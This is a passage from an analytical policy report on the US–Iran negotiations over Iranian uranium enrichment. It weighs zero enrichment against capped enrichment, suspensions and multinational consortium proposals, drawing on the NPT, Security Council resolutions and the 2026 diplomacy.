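Goodman's conclusion is the most persuasive: the treaty creates no explicit right to any particular technology, but it generally permits enrichment that is peaceful and under safeguards. Iran is therefore free to enrich under the NPT, but other governments have no duty to help and may offer money or threaten sanctions to dissuade it. The word "inalienable" does not prevent Iran from agreeing to stop, just as it did not prevent the UAE from agreeing not to enrich. Although this reading denies Iran the entitlement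 it claims, it gives Kroenig no legal ground for demanding zero enrichment from a member in good standing.

Article IV protects only nuclear activities that conform with the ban on acquiring weapons, and it is harder to say whether Iran's do. The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, and the United States concluded that Iran's secret programme was meant to produce weapons. Goodman argues that secret activities and safeguards violations remove the presumption that a programme is peaceful. But no international court has ruled on the matter, and the NPT has no clause that permanently strips a violator of its rights. Iran's past concealment is therefore a good legal argument for suspending enrichment until inspectors are satisfied, but a poor one for banning it permanently.

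### What the Security Council can require

The Security Council took the same course in 2006. Its demand for suspension bound Iran regardless of how Article IV is interpreted, because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions and gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. Goodman adds that the Council's powers predate the NPT and that the treaty did not reduce them.

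Defenders of Iran's position reply that the Security Council's powers have limits. The National Interest's *Iran Has a Right to Enrich* argues that the Council must act in accordance with the UN's purposes and cannot override peremptory norms, the few rules of international law from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. The general point is sound, but no court has placed enrichment in that category, and requiring a state to stop its centrifuges temporarily is very different from ordering it to commit a crime.

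Iran, Russia and China reject snapback and hold that resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, leaving Iran once again subject only to the NPT. If a Russian company sold Iran centrifuge parts, Britain would therefore consider the sale a breach of a binding resolution, but Russia would not. No court has automatic authority to settle the disagreement, and Russia and China can veto any new resolution meant to settle it.

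Snapback gives the governments that accept it a legal basis for imposing sanctions and demanding that Iran halt enrichment. A permanent ban would still need Iran's consent or a new UN Security Council decision.

### The gold standard and the Saudi agreement

Supporters of zero enrichment have one clear precedent for a country agreeing to it. The United Arab Emirates gave up domestic enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. American law requires such an agreement, called a 123 agreement after the relevant section of the Atomic Energy Act, before a country can make major nuclear imports from the United States. The UAE has since built its reactors with South Korean help and imports the fuel. Specialists call the commitment to forgo enrichment and reprocessing the "gold standard", and many members of Congress count acceptance of the Additional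 Protocol as part of it.

Washington insisted on the gold standard for more than a decade, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), but seldom secured it. Of the 26 US nuclear cooperation agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet it, according to Menton. The UAE's agreement also lets it seek a revision if a neighbour obtains more permissive terms from the United States.

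Saudi Arabia may now have obtained them. On 22 July 2026, five weeks after Trump signed the Islamabad memorandum, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an agreement that does not require the kingdom to give up enrichment. Under the terms described by the Arms Control Association (2026), the two countries would first carry out a two-year study. If they then agreed in writing, Saudi Arabia could host a plant using American technology and enriching uranium to 5%, and to 20% after a further study. American companies might run the plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. Saudi Arabia would not have to accept the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would apply extra inspections under a separate agreement only at sites involved in the cooperation.

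Several American officials have played down the enrichment clause. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material", and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said Saudi Arabia had no near-term reason to enrich because it did not yet have a reactor. Menton thinks the study may postpone the issue. Even so, the United States has put in writing a possible route to enrichment for Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors, after telling Iran, which has one, to import its fuel. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb "as soon as possible" if Iran did. Rubio once co-wrote a Senate bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to forgo enrichment. As secretary of state, he urged Iran in 2025 to buy its fuel abroad, and he also co-signed the memorandum recommending the Saudi agreement to Trump.

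The US-Saudi nuclear agreement weakens a longstanding argument for zero enrichment, that conceding enrichment to Iran would encourage its neighbours to demand it. In May, after Trump said that Iran could enrich once a moratorium ended, Sokolski (2026) predicted in *Getting Iran's Right to Enrich Wrong* that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Turkey and Egypt would want the same. Washington has since opened the possibility of Saudi enrichment without waiting for a deal with Iran. Sokolski and Squassoni are consistent because they oppose enrichment in both countries, but the Trump administration has to explain why zero enrichment should apply to Iran and not Saudi Arabia. The phrase "without discrimination" in Article IV of the NPT makes that awkward. Saudi Arabia used a similar argument against the gold standard, which it regards as unequal treatment of NPT members, according to J Street's *What to Know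 About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*.

### States that enrich without weapons

Iran often points out that other non-nuclear-weapon states enrich uranium, and American policy towards them has varied widely.

| State | Enrichment at home | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | None | Gave it up in 2009, with the right to seek better terms |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Possible after a joint study, to 5% and later 20% |
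| South Korea | None | Below 20% if a joint commission agrees; Trump dropped US opposition in November 2025 |
| Japan | Commercial plant | IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol |
| Germany and the Netherlands | Commercial plants | Run by Urenco, a company under joint British, Dutch and German supervision; IAEA and European inspectors |
| Brazil | Small plant | IAEA and joint Argentine–Brazilian inspectors; no Additional Protocol |

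These cases disprove Kroenig's claim that Washington has always opposed the spread of enrichment, at least in practice. Sokolski and Squassoni list many of the same exceptions and call them mistakes. Supporters of zero answer that Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were American allies, and that none had a record like Iran's. The Dutch case also helps their argument, because a lawful plant in a trusted country helped to start the programme that Washington is now trying to end. Khan worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco in the 1970s and took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold them to Iran, whose IR-1 centrifuge is based on them.

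Brazil is the closest parallel to Iran and the most difficult for supporters of zero enrichment. Its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s and learned to enrich uranium. Civilian governments then renounced weapons, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up an agency to inspect each other's plants. Despite its secret programme, Brazil earned enough trust to keep its centrifuges, and the United States accepted this. But Brazil earned that trust after a change of government, and alongside a neighbour that was opening its own plants to inspection on the same terms. Iran has had no such change since 2003, and its main regional adversary, Israel, has never joined the NPT and does not admit inspectors to its weapons-related sites.

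## The case for limited enrichment under inspection

Supporters of a cap accept much of the case against Iran. Kelsey Davenport, director of nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, agrees that Iran's first enrichment work violated its safeguards obligations and served a weapons effort, and that Iran has no civil reason to enrich to 60%. She still argued in the association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025) that an effective agreement did not need a ban on enrichment and that Iran would not accept one. The paper came out on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran.

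Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Robert Einhorn also favour negotiated limits, as do former JCPOA negotiators on both sides. Federica Mogherini, who led the talks for the European Union, called in April 2026 for positive incentives as well as pressure (Mogherini and Shah, 2026, *How to End the Iran Crisis*). The same month, Zarif proposed trading nuclear limits for the end of sanctions, a reopened Strait of Hormuz and a nonaggression pact (Vatanka, 2026, *Zarif's Peace Gambit Meets Tehran's Limits*).

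A May article in Foreign Policy argued that Tehran sees the American demand as amounting to unconditional surrender, but that there may be a way forward, according to Society Speaks' *The Myth of Zero Enrichment* (2026). The article was probably by Sina Azodi, who teaches Middle East politics at George Washington University. Lester (2026), in the Foreign Policy newsletter *This Week*, credits him that month with arguing that a negotiated outcome need not be zero-sum.

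### The alternative to a cap

Einhorn proposed in 2013 that governments compare a deal with the alternatives, not with the best outcome they can imagine. Brookings' *Is a Good Deal Possible* lists those alternatives as military force, attempts to promote regime change, and continued pressure. The United States has since tried both pressure and force.

This test favours a cap only if Iran will not agree to zero enrichment. No government of the Islamic Republic has accepted a permanent ban. Araghchi said in February 2026 that zero enrichment "can never be accepted by us", according to Middle East Eye's *Iran says right to enrich uranium is a red line in* (2026). In May, after ten weeks of war and ceasefire, Iran still refused a 20-year halt, according to an Iranian source cited in Iran International's *Iran ready to dilute enriched uranium, rejects transfer abroad* (2026).

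The war may be weaker evidence of Iran's resolve than it seems. Tabaar, in his interview with the Carnegie Endowment, says that Iran's leaders decided it was better to fight than to give up their red lines on enrichment. But he also says they expected an attack whether or not they reached a nuclear agreement. If so, they had nothing to gain by conceding, and their refusal does not show how they would have responded to an offer they believed.

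If Iran will not accept zero, the likely alternative to a cap is a programme with no agreed limits and few inspectors. CFR's *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* predicts that Iran would build many small workshops with advanced centrifuges, hoping that some escape detection. Some opponents of a cap also assume that Iran will not accept zero. John Bolton said in 2007, after leaving the Bush administration, that the choice was between force and an Iran with nuclear weapons.

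American policy had begun to move away from permanent zero enrichment well before the secret talks in Oman. In 2006, according to the Arms Control Association, Bush administration officials suggested that Iran could resume enrichment after a moratorium if it showed a "credible and coherent economic rationale". In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, told a House committee that Iran could one day enrich "under very strict conditions".

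However, Iran may also reject a useful cap. In November 2026 Baghaei said Iran was not set to suspend or reduce enrichment to reach a deal, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Taken literally, this rules out a cap as well as zero enrichment. It was probably a bargaining position, since Iran had offered a pause of several years in February, and in December Araghchi was still calling the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks, as Xinhua reported.

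### Knowledge, inspectors and incentives

Bunn (2026) argues in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that Iran's material, equipment and expertise "cannot be fully bombed away". He expects the war to leave a weaker but more embittered government, more determined to build a bomb. Davenport (2026) argues in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that an agreement could not fully remove Iran's capability either, because what Iran has learned since 2018 would let it rebuild quickly even after dismantling everything. Washington therefore cannot eliminate the risk and has to decide how much of it it can tolerate.

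This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for letting centrifuges run. A ban would require inspectors just as much, and running an enrichment plant would add to Iran's knowledge, which worries both camps.

Supporters of a cap answer that permission to enrich persuades Iran to admit inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* explains that ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material, so they do not give the IAEA the access it needs to establish what has happened to centrifuges that Iran never installed. After the 2025 strikes, those centrifuges are among the most important things to find. According to Bunn, Iran accepted inspections well beyond ordinary safeguards under the JCPOA and exported 97% of its enriched uranium.

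Davenport would ask for more this time. She wants Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, give inspectors daily access to enrichment plants and let them install instruments that measure enrichment continuously. Iran would also have to help the IAEA work out what Iran produced while access was limited, including centrifuges and uranium concentrate. She prefers fixed deadlines for answering the agency's requests to inspections "anywhere, anytime", which she thinks no state would grant.

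A ban could in principle come with the same inspections, since the UAE has accepted both a ban and the Additional Protocol. But Iran would be giving up more, so it would want more in return, and Washington has not offered terms that Iran will accept.

An agreement also has to give both governments a reason to keep it. A 2025 Foreign Affairs article, reposted by Vandenbroeck as *The Path to a Good-Enough Iran Deal*, proposes matching reversible Iranian steps with reversible American ones, so that either side could respond to a breach by withdrawing a benefit. It also proposes relaxing the sanctions that bar Americans from trading with Iran, which would give the United States a commercial reason to stay in the agreement. The JCPOA left most of those sanctions in place, so few American companies had business to lose when Trump withdrew.

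Einhorn sees enrichment as a means to a bomb, and the bomb as what an agreement should prevent. Brookings' *A Former U.S. Negotiator Maps the Iran End Game* quotes his argument that Washington can succeed by making any decision to build a weapon "extremely costly". He wanted to keep Iran as far as possible from a breakout, to get as much transparency as possible, and to have the president, Congress and allies agree in advance on how they would punish a violation.

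The two wars have damaged this strategy. A threat deters a government from building a bomb only if the government expects to be left alone for not building one. The United States attacked again in February 2026, although the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified the next month that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. Before that attack, the Arms Control Association's *Pragmatic Nuclear Priorities for Renewed U.S.-Iran Talks* proposed that the United States promise not to strike nuclear sites or scientists, or support Israeli strikes, if Iran fully restored safeguards, but such a promise would be harder to believe now.

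### Iran's reasons for enriching

Iranian officials describe enrichment mainly as a matter of independence and status. Araghchi said in February 2026 that Iran's insistence on enrichment was "not merely technical or economic" and came from "a desire for independence and dignity". Khamenei said in June 2025 that the American approach contradicted Iran's belief in self-reliance. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, has called enrichment the "foundation and pillar" of the country's nuclear industry.

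They also object to unequal treatment. Iran wants to be treated as an ordinary member of the NPT and does not want to bargain away what it regards as a right under Article IV, which the previous section discusses. In 2006 Ali Larijani, then Iran's national security adviser, asked why Americans who worried about the treaty were working with India, which had already built nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Broken Past, Broken Promises Make No Uranium Enrichment a Deal Breaker* records the remark.

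Iran's distrust of foreign suppliers goes back to the shah. He wanted to make his own reactor fuel, but American officials persuaded him to import it. Iran bought its share in Eurodif from Sweden in 1974, according to Nephew and Clawson of the Washington Institute. It received no uranium and recovered its investment of about $1 billion only after a long legal battle. The dispute was less one-sided than Iranian officials suggest, because the revolutionary government had halted the shah's reactor programme and had no power reactor to fuel. Still, Iran had paid for a guaranteed supply and learned that a change in political relations could end it.

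The failed fuel swap of 2009 added to this distrust, but Russia has since supplied fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, and sanctions have not stopped the deliveries. Iran's worry is therefore about future supply. That worry has become more reasonable because Russia has used energy exports as a political weapon since it invaded Ukraine.

According to the Arms Control Association, Iran also wants enrichment as insurance against another American withdrawal, a motive Iranian officials seldom state so plainly. Washington can reimpose sanctions quickly, but Iran would need years to replace a dismantled programme. If it kept some centrifuges running, it could respond to a breach by expanding enrichment, as it did from 2019. Iran therefore values even a small plant that could never fuel Bushehr. The other side fears such a plant because the same expansion would move Iran closer to a bomb.

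Finally, Iran's losses over the programme make enrichment politically harder to give up. The Stimson article cites the killing of Iranian scientists and billions of dollars in income lost to sanctions. Economists would advise ignoring these sunk costs, since no decision on enrichment can recover them, but an Iranian leader who gave it up would have to explain why the country had suffered for it, and each round of bombing has made that harder.

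### Why Iran refused free fuel

Witkoff told reporters on 3 March that during the February 2026 talks he had offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up enrichment, and that Iran had called this "an assault on our dignity". *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) analyses his account using recordings and transcripts that participants provided.

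Witkoff intended the fuel offer as a test. He reasoned that Iran would accept if it wanted only to make medical isotopes, and its refusal convinced him that "all they really wanted to do was enrich". He had already decided that the Tehran reactor was a pretext for stockpiling, because it held seven or eight years' supply of fuel. According to Davenport, the IAEA had openly recorded this stock of 45.5 kilograms of 20% uranium. That was less than a bomb would need, and it was in finished fuel assemblies, which Iran would have had to convert back into gas before enriching the uranium further.

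Iran had several reasons to refuse. Accepting would have meant conceding zero enrichment, which it had rejected at every earlier stage. Iran would also have depended for fuel on a government that had left the JCPOA while Iran was complying, and had then joined Israel's bombing in the middle of negotiations. Witkoff also gave no sign that he had worked out how to deliver the fuel. American exports would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and fuelling a reactor on Iranian soil posed technical and liability problems.

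The offer of fuel also did little for Iran, which already had years of fuel in storage and a Russian supplier. Witkoff was right that Iran wanted enrichment for its own sake, and its stored fuel undercuts its claim that it would soon need more 20% uranium. But a government that wanted insurance against the United States would also have refused the offer, so the refusal is poor evidence that Iran wanted a bomb.

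At Geneva on 26 February, Iran proposed to pause enrichment for several years and then enrich to as much as 20% for planned research reactors, under broad IAEA oversight and without accumulating enriched gas. Araghchi later said Iran had also offered to dilute its 60% enriched uranium. The physicist Robert Goldston calculated that this stock contained some 55,000 separative work units, about half the total in Iran's enriched uranium. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) concludes that dilution, combined with inspections and limits on later enrichment, was "well worth bargaining for".

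### The argument over sunsets

The most familiar objection to a cap is that it expires. The JCPOA's main limits on enrichment were due to end in 2026 and 2031, but some monitoring was to last longer. The IAEA would have monitored the manufacture of centrifuge rotors until 2036 and the supply of uranium concentrate until 2041. Iran's promises never to seek nuclear weapons and to avoid certain weapons-related work, such as computer simulation of a nuclear explosion, had no end date. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek its ratification by October 2023. Ratification would have made the protocol binding for as long as Iran stayed in the NPT.

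Defenders of the deal can fairly reply that not all of its terms were due to expire, but the limits that most lengthened Iran's breakout time were temporary. Their better argument is that leaving the deal ended those limits sooner. Iran began exceeding them in July 2019, six and a half years before the centrifuge cap was due to end and more than eleven years before the purity limit was.

Brookings' *Avoid any temporary deal on Iran's nukes* (2026) argues that Trump might have tried to extend the JCPOA's expiry dates instead of withdrawing, but it regards the temporary limits as the deal's biggest fault for three reasons. The NPT's ban on new nuclear-weapon states is permanent, and nobody can predict when Iran's government will become less dangerous. An end date could also suggest to Iranian hardliners and to neighbours such as Saudi Arabia that Iran may one day pursue a bomb.

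Most of the recent proposals for a cap reflect the criticism. Davenport's 2025 paper proposes keeping Iran's enrichment below 5% permanently, unless both governments agreed that a reactor needed a higher level. The article that Vandenbroeck reposted calls for a permanent agreement or one lasting 25 to 30 years.

In April 2026, American negotiators wanted Iran to stop enriching for 20 years, and Iran offered five. A 20-year ban would also expire, and unless another limit followed, Iran could build an enrichment plant of any size in the 2040s, when a permanent cap would still apply. Supporters of zero enrichment who would accept a 20-year ban therefore can't object to caps for expiring.

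A permanent cap would withdraw the JCPOA's promise that Iran would eventually be treated like other NPT members. Such treatment is one of Iran's main aims, and its angry reply to Guterres in December 2026 suggests it would resist the cap. The Foreign Affairs article also proposes making the agreement a treaty, so that a later president would find it harder to abandon. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it, and 52 asked for complete dismantlement in May 2025.

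### Money and threshold status

Iran can spend money from sanctions relief on missiles or armed groups, whatever a deal's terms on uranium. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* criticizes the June memorandum for promising economic benefits without requiring Iran to export its highly enriched uranium. Dubowitz and Stricker (2026) object to allowing enrichment by what they call the world's leading state sponsor of terrorism.

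The Arms Control Association would limit early sanctions relief to sectors that benefit ordinary Iranians and reverse it if Iran broke its commitments. Being able to reverse the relief gives Washington some control, but restricting it to certain sectors gives less, because Iran can spend the money it saves on food or medicine on something else. The Foreign Affairs article would add a separate Iranian commitment not to send missiles, rockets and drones to groups such as Hezbollah, backed by interdiction and sanctions.

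Sanctions relief would be equally a problem under a ban, since Iran would expect at least as much money for giving up more. Goldston goes further and argues that insisting on zero enrichment would use up bargaining power. He expects Washington would have to accept weaker limits on missiles, less restraint by Iran's allies or less freedom of navigation in the Gulf in return. His reasoning is persuasive if the United States has a fixed amount to offer. A government that thinks more pressure will produce concessions on every issue would reject that assumption, but the war has provided little evidence that pressure has this effect.

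Critics also say that a cap legitimises a threshold state, one that could build a bomb soon after deciding to. The Washington Institute recommends treating enrichment as "a binary issue rather than a sliding scale", because any permitted enrichment preserves the capability. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats a country's capacity to build weapons as a spectrum that includes skills as well as technology. The spectrum fits Iran better, because a country with 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67% is much further from a bomb than one with 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, even though both enrich.

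The critics are right that a cap would formally approve a programme that Iran began in secret. But Iran would keep the skills of a nuclear threshold state even under a ban, and a tight cap would move it further from the threshold than it was in 2025. The Foreign Affairs article warns that Iranian negotiators might reject strict limits for that reason.

### How small the programme would be

Supporters of a cap disagree about when enrichment could restart, how much Iran could do and for how long.

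| Proposal | At the start | Permitted programme | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms Control Association, June 2025 | Enrichment continues, preferably only at Natanz | Below 5%; agreed total capacity, with Iran choosing the machines | Purity limit permanent but open to review |
| Foreign Affairs article, 2025 | Enrichment at one above-ground plant; Natanz and Fordow close | Enough for near-term fuel needs; gas promptly converted to powder | Permanent, or 25 to 30 years |
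| Brookings, April 2026 | Very limited enrichment allowed immediately | Low-level, with full IAEA accounting | Permanent |
| Davenport, June 2026 | Suspension of several years | Reactor-grade only, based on proven need | Not specified |
| Iran's offer, February 2026 | Pause of several years | Up to 20%, with up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges | Based on a ten-year reactor plan |

Davenport changed her position after the bombing, when a freeze no longer required Iran to close working plants. She suggested using the freeze to develop shared fuel production with other countries.

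Almost all of these proposals tie the programme's size to Iran's "practical needs", the phrase that divided negotiators in 2014. Applied strictly today, that standard would permit very little enrichment, because Russia fuels Bushehr and the Tehran reactor uses only 5 to 7 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium a year. By the standard formula, producing that much from natural uranium takes about 190 to 270 SWU. Goldston estimates that a cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges delivers 912 SWU a year, so about 50 centrifuges would be enough. Starting from natural uranium, a plant that small would need nearly two decades to enrich enough uranium for one implosion bomb.

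Iran's February offer included 30 cascades, which would hold about 5,250 centrifuges. That is close to the 5,060 that the JCPOA allowed, but these newer machines could deliver more than 27,000 SWU a year, at least five times as much as the old ones and about a hundred times what the Tehran reactor uses. Iran said it needed this capacity for research reactors it had not yet built, a plan Davenport thought was probably too ambitious. She judged the offer too loose to be an effective barrier to a weapon, though she regarded it as an opening bid.

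The needs test also conflicts with the usual limit on purity. The only fuel Iran could sensibly make soon is for the Tehran reactor, which needs uranium enriched to about 20%. A 5% ceiling would allow only fuel that Russia already supplies. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that 20% was "a lot of enrichment" and that negotiators had been assuming "zero or something very, very limited". A cap on purity alone would have ruled out the small plant that Iran has some use for, while a 5% plant of the size Iran proposed could produce far more separative work than Iran needs for any reactor it now fuels itself.

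## Proposals between zero and a permanent cap

The size of an Iranian enrichment programme matters only if Washington accepts one at all. For twenty years, diplomats and physicists have looked for terms that would let Washington and Tehran settle that question without either losing. They have proposed a long suspension of enrichment, a plant owned by several countries, enrichment without a stockpile, and wording that neither grants nor denies a right to enrich. Several drafts combined two of these.

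### Twenty years or five

In Islamabad in April 2026, American negotiators asked for a suspension instead of the permanent ban they had demanded in February. According to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026), they suggested "20 years at a minimum" along with other restrictions, and Iran countered with a single-digit figure. Sanger and Pager put that figure at five years in *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran's nuclear enrichment*. They noted that a suspension would let Iran claim it had not permanently given up its right to make nuclear fuel. They also described the American proposal as covering "all nuclear activity", which taken literally would have shut Bushehr, but Axios' sources mentioned only enrichment.

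In Al Jazeera's *Why are the US, Iran arguing over duration of uranium enrichment ban?*, M. V. Ramana, who teaches disarmament at the University of British Columbia, said he could see no technical reason for either number and regarded both as bargaining positions. Ian Lesser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, thought the JCPOA partly explained them, because Trump had complained that its ten-year horizon was too short and so needed a number above ten, while Iran wanted one below it.

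A five-year suspension starting in 2026 would have ended in 2031, when the JCPOA's limits on purity and stockpile were due to expire, so Trump would have had trouble presenting it as an improvement. But Iran would have enriched no uranium in those years, whereas the JCPOA would have let it enrich to 3.67%. ABS News Service's *US Iran Negotiations Pivot on Length of Nuclear Suspension* (2026) quotes Rob Malley, who negotiated with Iran under Obama and Biden, as saying that a suspension of even a few years would be better than what the JCPOA achieved.

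Trump wavered on his own side's 20-year figure. He told the New York Post on 14 April, "I don't like the 20 years" (torre.news, *Twenty-year Iran uranium enrichment moratorium not enough*, 2026). A month later he said that 20 years was enough, provided it was "a real 20 years" (Davenport and Rostampour, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*, 2026).

By then the two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. *Iran offers uranium enrichment freeze in new three-stage framework to end war* (Kleiman, 2026) relayed an Al Jazeera report of an Iranian draft proposing a freeze of up to 15 years. Three days later, Axios' *U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war* (2026) cited three sources who said the halt would last at least 12 years and one who thought 15 was likely. In June, Ynet reported that American officials still expected about 15 years. CFR's *Trump's Iran Deal*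 reported that month that Washington was still pushing for 20 years and that Iran would not go above 10. The reports conflict, but on CFR's figures the gap between the two demands had shrunk from 15 years to 10.

Under the May draft, Iran would suspend all enrichment for more than a decade and could then enrich to 3.67%, the JCPOA's old ceiling. No American official has publicly endorsed the second part. Washington wanted any Iranian violation to lengthen the suspension, and was discussing a clause to bar Iran from operating underground nuclear sites.

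The effect of the penalty clause would have depended on who ruled on violations. If Washington alone decided, it could keep extending the suspension until it became a permanent ban, whereas Iran could block every extension if it had a vote. The two sides would probably have disputed what counted as a violation, as Iran and the E3 did in 2004.

### What a halt costs a country that is not enriching

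Iran had already stopped enriching uranium when the talks began, but Rubio said in February that the Iranians were "trying to get to the point where they ultimately can" (Brodersen, Gambrell and Lidman, 2026, *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks*). Satellite photographs showed activity at two of the bombed sites, which suggested that Iran was assessing the damage and perhaps recovering material.

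A suspension would therefore not reduce Iran's current production, but it would keep Iran from rebuilding, and that loss would grow each year. If Iran needed several years to build a new plant anyway, a five-year pause would mostly formalise the halt the bombing had already caused, and Iran would get sanctions relief in return. Over 20 years, experienced engineers would retire and suppliers would find other customers. Chris Featherstone, a political scientist at the University of York, told Al Jazeera that the longer enrichment stops, the harder it becomes to restart.

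The burden on Iran also depends on what the suspension covers. If it applied only to running centrifuges, Iran could spend the whole period manufacturing machines and digging halls, then start a large plant the day it ended. If it also covered manufacturing and construction, even five years would set Iran back. The list of forbidden activities could therefore matter more than the number of years, which attracted most of the public attention.

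Besides a suspension of enrichment, Washington wanted Iran's highly enriched uranium out of the country, while Iran offered to dilute it under monitoring. Mojtaba Khamenei, now Iran's supreme leader, reportedly feared that sending it abroad would leave Iran more exposed to attack. An Iranian member of parliament on the negotiating team said the two nuclear demands together had prevented a deal in Islamabad. Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, warned that negotiators would hit a "serious obstacle" if enrichment became an "all or nothing" question.

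Netanyahu's position was another difficulty. In April he described the American aim as no enrichment "in the coming years, and that could be in decades", which is compatible with a suspension. On 24 May he said he and Trump had agreed that a final deal must dismantle Iran's enrichment sites. The June memorandum postponed the issue, and the two sides never agreed on the number of years.

### A plant with several owners

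A consortium would put enrichment under the control of several governments, so none could divert the plant to weapons work without the others noticing. Iran raised versions of the idea as early as 2005. According to Responsible Statecraft, Rouhani offered that year to share enrichment technology with other Persian Gulf states, and Ahmadinejad told the UN that Iran was ready for a "serious partnership" with other countries.

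Sir John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a former analyst for the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, worked out the most detailed early design for multilateral enrichment in Iran. They described it in *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation* (The Forward, September 2006). Iran and the E3 would sign a treaty creating a commercial partnership. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment and sites to the partnership and promise not to enrich outside it. The partnership would begin with Iran's own centrifuges and replace them with machines leased from Urenco, the European enrichment company. It would install up to about 50,000 of these machines in batches over seven years or more.

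Thomson and Forden planned to protect the technology by "black boxing" it, which meant enclosing the sensitive parts of each centrifuge behind opaque barriers. Only nationals of Urenco's member countries could handle Urenco centrifuges, and most of the workers on every shift would be foreigners. The partnership would sell its fuel on the world market, and Iran would buy it on the same terms as anyone else. They also thought the plan would make a covert programme harder, because foreign colleagues would know what Iran's specialists were doing.

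Lewis (2006), in *Best Option in a Bad Situation*, thought multinational plants were promising but doubted that Iran would accept this one. The United States was also opposed, having refused any consortium with large-scale enrichment inside Iran, according to Nephew and Clawson (2025) in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*.

The idea of multinational enrichment returned after the JCPOA. Rising Powers Initiative describes a proposal to turn Natanz into a multinational plant over the following decade, so that outsiders could still see what was happening there after the JCPOA's limits expired. In 2023 Mousavian, by then at Princeton University, and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel proposed a consortium for the Middle East. *Beyond Iran* (Mousavian, 2025) proposed a Persian Gulf consortium as the first of two steps towards ridding the region of nuclear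 weapons. Two days before that article appeared, Araghchi had proposed a consortium to the Americans in Muscat. Its members would include Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and possibly the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*.

### The American version of 2025

Witkoff's written proposal of 31 May 2025 adopted the consortium, but as a way to reach zero enrichment. Under the terms listed in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Iran would temporarily reduce its enrichment to 3%, take its underground plants out of operation, stop developing new centrifuges and build no new enrichment sites. It would accept the Additional Protocol immediately. Iran would receive sanctions relief only after the United States and the IAEA judged that it had shown "real commitment".

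The requirement that Iran dismantle "critical infrastructure" for conversion, which produces the uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas that centrifuges enrich, conflicted with the other terms. If this covered the whole conversion line, the plants Iran was allowed to keep running could have enriched only the UF6 already in storage.

The proposal was also vague about when Iranian enrichment would end. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reported that Iran would have to stop once it began receiving any benefit from the promised reactors and shared plants. The Arms Control Association wrote that enrichment would be phased out as the consortium came into being. The two end dates could have been many years apart, since reactors and enrichment plants take a long time to build. Under either version, Iran would have had a reason to delay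 the consortium meant to replace its own programme.

The more serious disagreement was over location. Washington had said the shared plant could not be in Iran. Iran's foreign ministry replied on 2 June that a consortium could "in no way replace enrichment on Iranian soil", as quoted in Iran International's *Consortium cannot replace enrichment inside Iran, says Tehran* (2025). On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, Iran Daily's *Iranian Deputy FM Stands Firm on Enrichment Rights* (2025) carried an interview in which a deputy foreign minister ruled out moving even just the enrichment step abroad.

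Omani and Saudi officials had discussed building the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. Iran could then say it was still enriching, and the United States could say that the enrichment was not on Iranian soil. But Iranian officials planned to ask for one of their own islands, Kish or Qeshm, where the United States could not have said this. The consortium therefore did not settle whether Iran could enrich on its own soil. A plant in Iran would be a form of capped enrichment with foreign staff, while putting it elsewhere would give Iran a shareholding but no enrichment at home.

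Iran softened its position a little after the June war. Its ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, still wanted a consortium to supplement the national programme. But he told an interviewer that he had no objection in principle to confining Iran's enrichment to a consortium operating inside the country, according to Iran Daily's *UN envoy*. He also said Iran was prepared to send its 20% and 60% uranium abroad in exchange for yellowcake, the concentrate made from uranium ore. Both positions were more flexible than anything Iran offered by November 2026, when its security chief refused to let any of the material leave.

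Responsible Statecraft has since described an arrangement in which Iran would make the centrifuges and the enrichment would take place in another country or on an Iranian island. Iran would keep a skill it values, but it would also keep the factories that a covert programme would need most, so the arrangement is a poor deal for anyone worried about hidden enrichment plants.

### Whether Iran could seize the plant

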